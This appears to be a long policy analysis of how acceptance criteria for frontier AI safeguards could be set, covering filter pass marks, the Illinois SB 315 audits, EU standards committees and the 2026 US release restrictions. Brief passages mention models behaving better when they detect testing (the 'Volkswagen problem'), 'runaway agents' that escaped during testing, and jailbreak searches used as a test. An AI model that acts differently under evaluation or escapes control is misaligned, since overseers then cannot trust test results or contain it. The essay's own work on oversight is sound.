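| Jailbreak search | Experts who know the design find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours | One trick could unlock every answer |
| False alarms | The filter blocks no more than 1 in 100 harmless biology questions | A filter that blocked everything would pass |
| Retesting | After any change to the model or filter, and every three months | An old result could cover a new product |
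| Repair | The developer fixes a reported jailbreak within seven days or restricts access | A known weakness could stay open |

Choosing a pass mark can take considerable judgement. Suppose the committee wants the filter to stop at least 98% of attempts. If the committee allows ten successes in 500 attempts, which is exactly 2%, a filter that really lets 3% through would still pass about one time in nine. If it allows only four, a filter that lets 2% through has less than a 3% chance of passing, but one that lets only 1% through would fail more often than not. A larger test would reduce that problem but cost more.

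The committee would also have to decide on a basis for the 98% pass mark. In the earlier example, stopping 98% of 1,000 attempts left 0.1 expected events a year. With 10,000 attempts, the filter would have to stop 99.8% to keep the risk the same. To show that with the usual 95% confidence, a laboratory would need to run about 1,500 test attempts without a single one getting through. The committee could tie the pass mark to the number of likely attackers, but nobody knows that number.

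These calculations treat each attempt as independent, but an attacker who finds one good jailbreak can use it for all 500 questions. The draft therefore needs a separate search for jailbreaks.

### The soft link in California's law

SB 53 mentions standards but makes none binding. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company would probably comply with that clause by writing that it had read ISO/IEC 42001 and preferred its own procedures. The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone slightly further by requiring developers to consider such guidance. New York and Illinois followed California's general approach, and neither wrote a technical standard for safeguards into its law.

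A standard can become binding if a developer promises in its framework to meet it. If a company adopted the invented filter standard, the attorney general could sue over the fifth successful attempt without having to argue about what "adequate" means. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the standard out of the framework, or write that the company's approach is "informed by" it.

In a negligence case, a plaintiff could also cite a well-known standard as evidence of what a reasonable developer does, even if the defendant had never agreed to it. A developer that met the standard could cite it in its defence.

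### Is it too early to write one?

Standards normally assume that independent laboratories can run the same test and get the same result. Bisconti and Galisai explain that this is hard with AI because the same model can respond differently to the same input, small changes in test data can sharply alter its score, and developers update their models often. In March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment had already put risk assessment first among the unsolved problems of AI standards.

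Bisconti and Galisai propose counting a test as reproducible if the property it measures stays stable when laboratories vary the conditions in controlled ways, even if the outputs are not identical. Laboratories would also report how much their results vary. Where nobody knows the right threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that a standard could require a gradual release with monitoring. This is sensible, but the standard would again prescribe a process, without giving outsiders a limit to compare the result with.

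They also argue that general AI standards cannot set thresholds that suit every sector, since an error rate tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would leave the thresholds to separate profiles for particular uses. This is less of an obstacle for a filter against biological weapons, which has one narrow purpose, but nobody can yet convert such a filter's score into a reliable estimate of harm. A committee could still choose a pass mark, much as governments choose speed limits without agreeing on an acceptable number of deaths, but it should not present that number as a scientific finding.

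A more practical worry is that standards take too long to write. SecureBio found that refusal rates can shift within three months. CEN and CENELEC needed more than three years to produce a management standard, and a test written at that pace would be obsolete on publication. A committee could reduce the problem by setting the required result in the standard and letting a laboratory update the attacks every few weeks. The European Commission describes the standards it has requested for high-risk systems as "technology-neutral and performance-based", which would suit this division of work. But the laboratory would then decide how hard the test is, so it too would need to be independent of the developers.

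### Who sits on the committee

A performance standard would let a committee, rather than the developer, decide how much risk is acceptable, so it matters who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted experts' affiliations to be public and consultants to name their clients.

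The Commission replied that more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, citing a JTC 21 questionnaire launched in March 2025. It also defended a central role for industry, whose staff have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. Outsiders cannot easily check the questionnaire result because the Commission holds no official statistics, the membership list omits professional affiliations, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who the others work for. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

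The number of participants may matter less than their time and expertise. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and a frontier developer could spend more than that on one team. A filter standard needs people who know how to defeat filters, and many of them work for the companies that sell filters. Hallensleben lists "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" among the risks JTC 21 faces.

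The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act. If problems emerge after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the reference. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard aligns with the law. The distinction between technical content and legal alignment would be hard to apply to a limit on catastrophic risk, because Article 55 contains no number to check the committee's choice against.

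A weak standard could leave the AI Office worse off. Suppose the Commission cited a standard that required filters to stop 98% of attempts, however many people used the model. A developer facing 10,000 attempts a year would pass with one expected event a year. Today the Office can ask that developer to justify its criterion. With the standard in place, the developer would be legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covered, and the Office would have to prove otherwise. The Office could probably still order mitigations if its own tests raised a serious concern, but the developer would point out that the Commission had approved the pass mark.

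## Illinois requires an outside audit, 2026

Legislators have repeatedly proposed that auditors check AI developers' safety practices, much as accountants check companies' books every year. Illinois became the first US state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the law, because the first ones are not due until 2028.

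### Audit clauses that did not survive

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with a section that included the duty to take reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The auditor probably could not have done that without judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

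Later audit clauses were narrower. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require yearly audits of whether developers followed their own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The version Newsom signed that September had no audit clause. The committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, lists other California bills, on subjects from chatbots to health care, that had audit clauses in earlier versions. New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

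The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations described the AI auditing ecosystem as "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures, no rules of professional conduct and too few resources for complicated work. NetChoice, another technology trade association, made the same complaint about the Illinois bill in *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026), under the heading "Mandating Nonexistent Infrastructure". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill despite these objections.

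### What the Illinois auditor must do

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. That section covers the developer's framework, the report it publishes with each new model, and a ban on materially false statements. Much of the section closely follows California's SB 53.

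Auditors don't need a licence, but they must show competence, including "experience employing or contracting with" experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

The developer must hand over all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the act. It may restrict note-taking and copying, and may make the auditor read documents on its premises. The act does not explicitly give auditors the right to interview staff or run their own tests on a model. A developer could argue that new tests are unnecessary for an audit of compliance.

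The lack of interviews may matter more than it seems. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

The auditor must report whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the section and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior people are in charge and have real authority. The report must describe the auditor's methods, name its team and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

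Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the same grounds as in California. The attorney general might have to use the office's general investigative powers to read the whole report.

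Skipping the audit can bring a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. A bad report doesn't itself bring a fine, but a breach the auditor finds may be a separate violation. Only the attorney general can sue over such a breach. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

### Could adequacy come in through the wording?

Substantial compliance depends on whether a company kept its commitments, so the hypothetical company whose safeguards stop 60% of misuse attempts could get a clean report. The auditor would report a deviation for its competitor, which stopped 97% instead of the promised 98%, unless the auditor thought the shortfall too small to be material.

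The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also reads the law this way, and defends it as a modest requirement on that basis. Some lawyers describe the audits more broadly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the auditors as "examining model risks and mitigations", and Cooley writes that AI audits involve verifying the "actual effectiveness" of mitigations.

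The broader reading has reasonable support. As in California, a developer must describe in its framework how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards and how it uses third parties to assess them, and it must then do what it describes. An auditor checking compliance therefore has to find out whether the adequacy review happened, and a review that ignored the failed tests arguably doesn't count. If the developer promised in its framework that outside testers would assess the filters, the auditor has to look for their findings.

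How far this gets depends on what the developer wrote. All but the last of the clauses below are invented.

| Clause in the framework | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|
| The head of product decides whether safeguards are adequate in light of the benefits | Whether that person reviewed the evidence and decided |
| Safeguards must stop 98% of attempts in a named test | Whether the company ran the test properly and what the result was |
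| Residual risk must stay below 0.01 expected events a year | Whether the company's evidence supports its estimate |
| "We may also solicit external expert input" | Very little, since the company complies either way |

The third clause would require the auditor to check the company's work fairly thoroughly, including how it estimated the number of attackers. But the company would still have chosen the limit of 0.01, and if it had chosen 1 instead, the auditor would have to apply that.

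The ban on false statements probably widens the audit, because it is part of the section being audited. An auditor can't check a developer's claim that a risk is low without examining the evidence behind it. In California an outsider does this only if the attorney general investigates, but in Illinois it should happen every year. The auditor would still be comparing the risk with the company's description of it, so a company that openly admitted a high risk would pass. The act also has California's exception for honest and reasonable mistakes.

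Auditing whether a company follows its own rules can still catch serious failures. Anthropic's blocking filters were off on its contractor platforms for about eleven months, and an auditor who traced which traffic went through the filters might have discovered this sooner. An auditor who read only policies and meeting minutes would probably have missed it. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have established what protections OpenAI had in place at launch. But that auditor, hired by OpenAI, would then have had to decide what OpenAI's ambiguous clause meant.

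### Auditing standards without accounting standards

SB 315 tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are the profession's audit rules, such as how independent the auditor must be and how much evidence to collect. Frontier AI safety has no accepted equivalent. The phrase might mean that auditors must apply the accounting rules as far as they fit, or that they must follow whatever standards the few organisations doing this work accept. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency clarify the phrase in non-binding guidance.

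Using the accountants' rules could also encourage developers to write clearer commitments. When American accountants examine something other than financial statements, their professional standards require criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk probably would not meet those requirements. A strict firm might refuse to give an opinion on such a clause, and the developer could then either write a clearer one or look for a less strict firm.

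Even with better auditing standards, a larger gap would remain. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that the company doesn't write. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes them and the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises them. A software company can't record a sale as soon as a customer shows interest, even if it applies that policy consistently, and an auditor who let it through would be at fault.

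In an Illinois audit, the developer's framework plays the role that accounting rules play in a financial audit. If the framework counts a model as safe enough once the head of product is satisfied, it is much like an accounting policy that counts a customer's interest as a sale. The auditor can criticise the controls around the head of product's decision but can't replace the rule.

Financial auditors don't judge everything either. A clean opinion means that the accounts are presented fairly, not that the business is sound. Investors can read the accounts and decide whether to take the risk, but people who might catch an engineered disease can't opt out after reading a developer's audit report.

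### Assurance levels

Some proposals would give auditors a wider job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such auditing as verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices "against relevant standards". It proposes that auditors cover the whole company, including models it uses only in-house, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy chief at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched alongside the paper.

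The paper grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which the paper recommends as a baseline and which has already been piloted, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, with ordinary remote access to several versions of the model and limited private information. Level 2 audits take months. Auditors get partial access to the system's inner workings, read documents such as unredacted safety cases and interview staff in several departments. At level 4, auditors verify the company continuously and look for attempts to deceive them. This gives enough confidence to support an international treaty.

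Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a discussion published by Lawfare, called the problem of deception the "Volkswagen problem". Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An AI model may also behave differently when tested, without anyone at the company intending it. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, told models different things about who was using them and found that they tended to answer more cautiously when told the user worked at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an auditor who tests a model through a developer's staff accounts could see slightly better behaviour than customers get.

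An assurance level measures how confident the auditor can be in a finding. It does not set an acceptance criterion, though the "relevant standards" in the paper's definition could set one if they included a limit on risk.

### Licensed verifiers

For a few months in 2026, a California bill would have had the state write something like that standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* describes an earlier version of the bill, under which private bodies designated by the state would have certified that developers exercised "heightened care". These bodies could have withdrawn certification from a model that did not meet their requirements.

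By June 2026 the bill instead provided for a seven-member state commission that would have published an "advanced safety standard". The standard would have included criteria for judging whether safeguards were adequate and whether a system's level of risk was appropriate, given its purpose, the people it affects, and the severity and likelihood of harm. State-approved auditors called independent verification organisations would have applied the standard, but assessment would have been voluntary.

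The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to judge AI in health care, finance, infrastructure and every other field. This is a good objection to a commission for all of AI, but it is weaker against a standard that covers only a handful of frontier models and a few catastrophic risks.

The version of SB 813 that Newsom signed on 9 September left out the commission and the advanced standard. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating verifiers. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and developers don't have to hire a verifier. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is relevant but does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405,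 sets up a state registry and bars unregistered people and companies from conducting AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

A California verifier could therefore tell a developer that its safeguards are inadequate, using a test the developer did not write. But the developer chooses the verifier, and can pick the one with the easiest test or not use one at all. The agency can suspend a verifier for failing to follow appropriate standards, which may limit how much verifiers compete to be lenient if officials are willing to examine methods as well as paperwork. Virginia may also license auditors. Its legislature asked a state commission in 2026 to recommend a licensing system.

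In June 2026 U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the verifier would check whether the developer complies with the act and whether the developer's framework and its response to the risks it detects are adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verifiers, review their results and refer problems to the Attorney General.

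This would make judging whether safeguards are adequate part of an auditor's job. But the center's standards for developers would be voluntary, so two verifiers could apply different limits to the same model. If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could let developers comply with it instead of SB 315, provided that the federal requirements on audits and incident reports were at least substantially equivalent.

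Anthropic also published a proposal that June for an independent evaluator to review a developer's risk report and publish its conclusions, including any disagreement with the developer's overall risk assessment. This would examine the developer's risk estimate much more rigorously than an Illinois audit does. But the evaluator could agree that the risk was moderate without having to say whether a moderate risk was acceptable.

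### Who would do the work

There is no official count of qualified auditors. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported SB 315, named two groups of candidates in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. One is the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The other is the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of smaller research organisations that includes METR, Transluce and AVERI.

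The accounting firms have large staffs and long experience of checking internal controls, but few people who know how to jailbreak a model. The research groups have such people, but not many. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If a thorough audit takes ten people six months, and six developers each need one every year, the audits would require 30 person-years of work annually, more than twice what AVERI's planned staff could do if they did nothing else. Chiodo would want even larger teams, with an expert to match every role on the developer's side, and many of those experts could earn far more by building models.

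NetChoice concluded from the shortage of auditors that Illinois had set "an impossible" bar. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement will draw auditors into the field. This reply is convincing for the audit SB 315 requires. A large accounting firm with some technical contractors could check whether a filter was running and whether a committee met, and the act's competence rule allows that arrangement. There is also a European precedent for auditing technology companies in an unfamiliar area. Cooley points out that the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms.

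The shortage is a much stronger argument against mandatory audits of whether safeguards are adequate. Those audits require people who can attack the safeguards and challenge a risk estimate, skills that accountants cannot learn from a checklist.

### Who would pay

Under SB 315 the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the following year. The act bans fees that depend on the result, but the auditor still wants to keep the client. The act also doesn't define the "financial interest" that disqualifies an auditor. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's business products, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give its staff Anthropic's Claude. If the phrase covers only ownership, both firms could audit those companies. The research groups also have ties to developers. Employees of leading AI companies have donated to AVERI, and some evaluators already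 work inside developers by agreement.

The Transparency Coalition relies on reputation to keep auditors honest, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example also shows the limits of reputation, because Andersen approved those books for years while earning large consulting fees from Enron. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, requiring them to rotate the partners in charge, and creating a board to inspect audit firms. SB 315 contains no comparable rules.

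An auditor's reputation also suffers only if its mistakes come to light. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its accounts, but a weak filter against biological misuse can look fine for years if no capable attacker tries it. If an attacker eventually got through, an Illinois auditor could truthfully say that it had not been asked to judge whether the filter was strong enough.

In June, Anthropic suggested funding evaluators through the government or a common pool, so that they would not depend financially on any one developer. A pool would help most if a public body also assigned the auditors, since developers could not then choose or drop them. Illinois already has a way to collect the money, because large developers must share the state's cost of administering SB 315 from 2027, but each developer will still pay its own auditor directly.

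## Governments step in before release, 2026

An auditor in Illinois will report on models already in use and will have no power to stop a release. In June 2026 the US government took two models off the market and limited the launch of a third. It acted without a law written for that purpose, and it has not published the standard it uses to judge models.

### The order, the ban and GPT-5.6

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes it as an attempt to oversee the cybersecurity risks of the most advanced models while keeping the administration's stance against regulation. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the order invites developers to submit their models for benchmarking and lets them give the government confidential access to a "covered frontier model"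 for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days.

The order states that it creates no licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. The LessWrong commentary predicted that all frontier laboratories would take part anyway, and called the arrangement a licensing requirement in practice.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models. Export-control law restricts who may receive sensitive technology, and it can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic probably withdrew Fable 5 for everyone because a company that sells to the general public cannot easily tell which customers are American. The Brennan Center called the ban "chaotic" and thought it might preview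 how the administration would regulate AI.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed leaks about its new GPT-5.6 models, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Under pressure from the administration, the company would at first offer them only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the technology industry had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, but by the end of the month some in it were longing for Biden-style regulation.

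### What the government accepted

Anthropic's two models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the ban, once the company had added its filter against the jailbreak that prompted the ban. The simplest guess is that officials, if they had a criterion, required Anthropic to fix the weakness that had alarmed them.

How much such a repair lowers the residual risk depends on how many attackers relied on the jailbreak. In the invented example, 20 attempts a year get past the safeguards, which leaves 0.1 expected events a year. If ten of those attempts use a known jailbreak, a filter that stops 99% of them roughly halves the risk, to 0.05. If only two do, the same 99% filter lowers the risk to about 0.09.

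The repair also explains Fable 5's return better than Mythos 5's. If Anthropic sold Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, as it does with the later Mythos 5.2, officials may have relied more on that vetting than on any filter.

For GPT-5.6, the government itself chose the customers. It apparently judged the safeguards adequate for organisations it had vetted but not yet for the public, without publishing a limit on risk.

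A company would have had few ways to contest a decision like the one of 12 June. The main export-control statute, passed in 2018, exempts the government's decisions from most of the usual rules on public notice and court review, although a company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional. Four days before the ban, Heath (2026) similarly argued in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

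### An unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to make it public. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it "voluntary" in name only. On 2 September, Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had sued to enforce its request for information about the framework.

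Six weeks later, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists all three among its open questions. The last one affects Britain's AISI and the EU's AI Office, which also judge safeguards, because they can test a model before release only if the developer is allowed to share it. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

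Some secrecy makes sense, because if officials published their test questions, developers could train models to pass them and hackers could learn what the government fears most. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, who decides, or how much risk a model may carry.

A secret criterion also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government treats companies alike. Suppose two developers each submit a model with an estimated 0.1 expected events a year, and officials clear one and delay the other. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the officials found a flaw in the second company's evidence or disliked its chief executive.

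Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) took a kinder view of the June order in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, arguing that it creates scaffolding that a workable system of regulation would need but fails to make that system mandatory. This view is compatible with Heath's criticism, even though Heath's seems to point towards less government power. Congress could make testing compulsory and also require officials to follow published rules and defend their decisions in court.

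At the end of September, the White House turned instead to a voluntary agreement. Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures could improve how a company judges its own safeguards, but internal controls and board oversight still leave that judgment to the company.

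### OpenAI's version: a test without a veto

In mid-2026 OpenAI proposed a framework called Democratic Governance of Frontier AI. Its main proposal is a mandatory pre-release evaluation by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that CAISI could not block a release under this framework. If CAISI missed a deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the result.

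The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow. For illustration, suppose five developers each release six models a year, the deadline is four weeks, and one team needs all four weeks to test a model. Testing all thirty models would take 120 weeks of work, which three teams could manage if the releases were evenly spaced. But rivals tend to release close together. If four of them submitted models in the same week, the teams could test only three before the deadline, and the fourth would be released untested, even though it could be the most dangerous.

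Even after a finished test, the developer would set the acceptance criterion and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI concluded that the safeguards let through far too many misuse attempts, the company could still launch the next day. The test would be worth having because it would improve the evidence, publishing the report would embarrass a company that launched anyway, and the report might later help a plaintiff.

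### Amodei's version: a power to block

Dario Amodei's November plan would let the government block a frontier model's commercial release, training or internal use if the model presented "an unacceptable risk to the public". OpenAI's framework does not give the government this power. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the plan's principles, which would require a company to assess a new frontier model's risks each time it began training the model or using it in-house. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would then test the model.

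The power over internal use matters because the summer's runaway agents escaped during testing. A power limited to commercial releases would not cover that stage, and the EU's rules may not either.

"Unacceptable risk" is no more precise than the "unreasonable risk" that New York's Legislature removed from the RAISE Act. Amodei's answer is that decisions should follow "a well-defined administrative process" so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secretive judgement calls. Anthropic seems to have been subject to that kind of judgement call in June. In American law, an administrative process usually means that an agency publishes its rules, gives reasons based on a written record, and has to defend them if the company goes to court.

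Drug approval is the familiar model for government review before release. A manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The agency weighs the benefits against the risks. If it refuses approval, the manufacturer can ask for a hearing and then appeal to a federal court. FDA officials also use judgement, but they have trials that measure what the drug did to patients. Officials judging a misuse filter would have to guess far more.

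Because of that guesswork, the burden of proof could decide many cases. Suppose the law set a limit of 0.1 expected events a year and the evidence for some model was consistent with anything from 0.01 to 1. The developer could not sell the model if it had to prove that the risk was below the limit, as a drug company would, but it could if the government had to prove that the risk was above the limit.

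The US Constitution might put the burden of proof on the government. Courts are suspicious of laws that require permission before someone can speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to act quickly, to go promptly to a judge, and to prove that the film was not protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. An agency's power to license models would also be much easier to defend in court if Congress had clearly granted it by statute.

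Amodei wants two further limits on what approval would mean, and Mowshowitz (2026) supports both in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Federal law should mostly set minimum requirements, so that states can require more. A company that complies should also still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care, so federal clearance alone would not defeat a negligence claim.

The plan also includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to help build later ones. An agency could extend it. The period would apply however good the safeguards are, so no one would have to judge them, though officials could use the time for tests. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates with high uncertainty that the period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

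### A number for the harm

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals to Congress that came closer to a definite test. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies".

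These figures, which match California's, set how large a harm must be, but an acceptance criterion also needs a likelihood, and "threaten" could imply several different ones. Suppose a model is expected to cause 0.1 attacks a year, each killing 60 people. An official who blocks any model with a realistic chance of such an attack would block this one. An official who counts expected deaths would get six a year, which is below the threshold, and approve it. Now suppose another model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills a million people. The official who counts expected deaths would get 100 a year and block it, while one who blocks only models that are likely to cause a catastrophe would approve it.

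Congress could settle this by writing the likelihood into the law or telling an agency to set it. Anthropic (2026) had already proposed in June that developers test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, though it said it was more confident about some parts of its framework than others. A fixed list of risks would at least stop an official from blocking a model for an unrelated reason, such as the political opinions in its answers.

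### Bills in Congress and a report in Parliament

In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed that an AI Safety Board decide instead. A president could find a board harder to direct than the Commerce Department, depending on who could appoint and dismiss its members.

A rival bill had better prospects. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that month that Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were drafting it with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and that people close to the talks thought no other bill could pass before 2027. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties had turned to the subject after the summer's cyber incidents, out of fear of losing control of frontier models.

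Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections and take over in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects them to push for a law but notes that the White House may have little enthusiasm for it. Trump could veto a bill giving officials formal power to block models, even though his administration has used an informal power to do so.

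In Britain, the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. The report covers acceptable risk, the verification of companies' claims and the power to stop a model. Ministers had given evidence on AI to MPs in July, recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). A British power to stop a model would have the same territorial limit as the EU's.

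The actual and proposed American arrangements differ most in what happens after a bad result. The last row of this table is a scheme that some people in the industry favour.

| Arrangement | Who decides | By what test | What a developer can do about a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, June 2026 | Commerce Department | None made public | Very little in court |
| OpenAI's framework | The developer, after CAISI's tests | The developer's own | Release the model anyway |
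| Amodei's plan | The government | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | Contest it through an administrative process |
| Safety-case-based pacing | Outside auditors | Whether the safety case convinces them | Stop and address their concerns |

### Can officials judge the safeguards?

The shortage of specialists is a serious objection to all these schemes. The EU's AI Office is already stretched, even though it doesn't have to clear every model before launch. But the American task is smaller than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that at this scale the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster than under OpenAI's plan to build a private assessment industry from scratch. That would take a few good teams rather than a large bureaucracy, though the government would have to pay enough to keep them.

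Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that more staff would not help if nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Judges would then rely on unprincipled opinions, under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects this to lead to "safetywashing", where companies carry on as dangerously as before but with official approval.

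This argument is more convincing for dangers from the model itself than for misuse. A red team can show that a filter against biological misuse is weak, and an official can reject it on that basis. Proving that a filter is strong enough is much harder, but an official who can only identify weak filters would still do some good. Even weak safeguards are difficult to identify in a model that may behave well only when it suspects it is being tested.

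Westover also objects that blocking a release may come too late. A thief could steal a company's research ideas before it had built any dangerous model. Amodei's plan partly addresses this by covering training and internal use, but officials could still act too late if they have to wait for a particular model to look dangerous. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which would avoid the need to judge each model's safety.

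### Delay, politics and capture

Stratfor warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. The size of this effect depends on the kind of delay. A fixed 30-day review moves every launch back by a month, but the company can keep working on its next model during the review, so it can still release models as often. According to the LessWrong commentary, 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, so a review of that length would leave customers using a model that its maker had already surpassed. An open-ended ban like the one in June is worse for a company because the company cannot plan around it.

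Amodei replies that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, such as tighter controls on chips. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. They disagree about how much time safety requires. Competition with China is a weak reason to refuse officials who want a month to check a filter.

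Legislation can also be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A law that specified today's tests in detail could be out of date before the first case was brought under it, so Congress would probably have to leave the tests to an agency and set only the limit on risk and the right of appeal.

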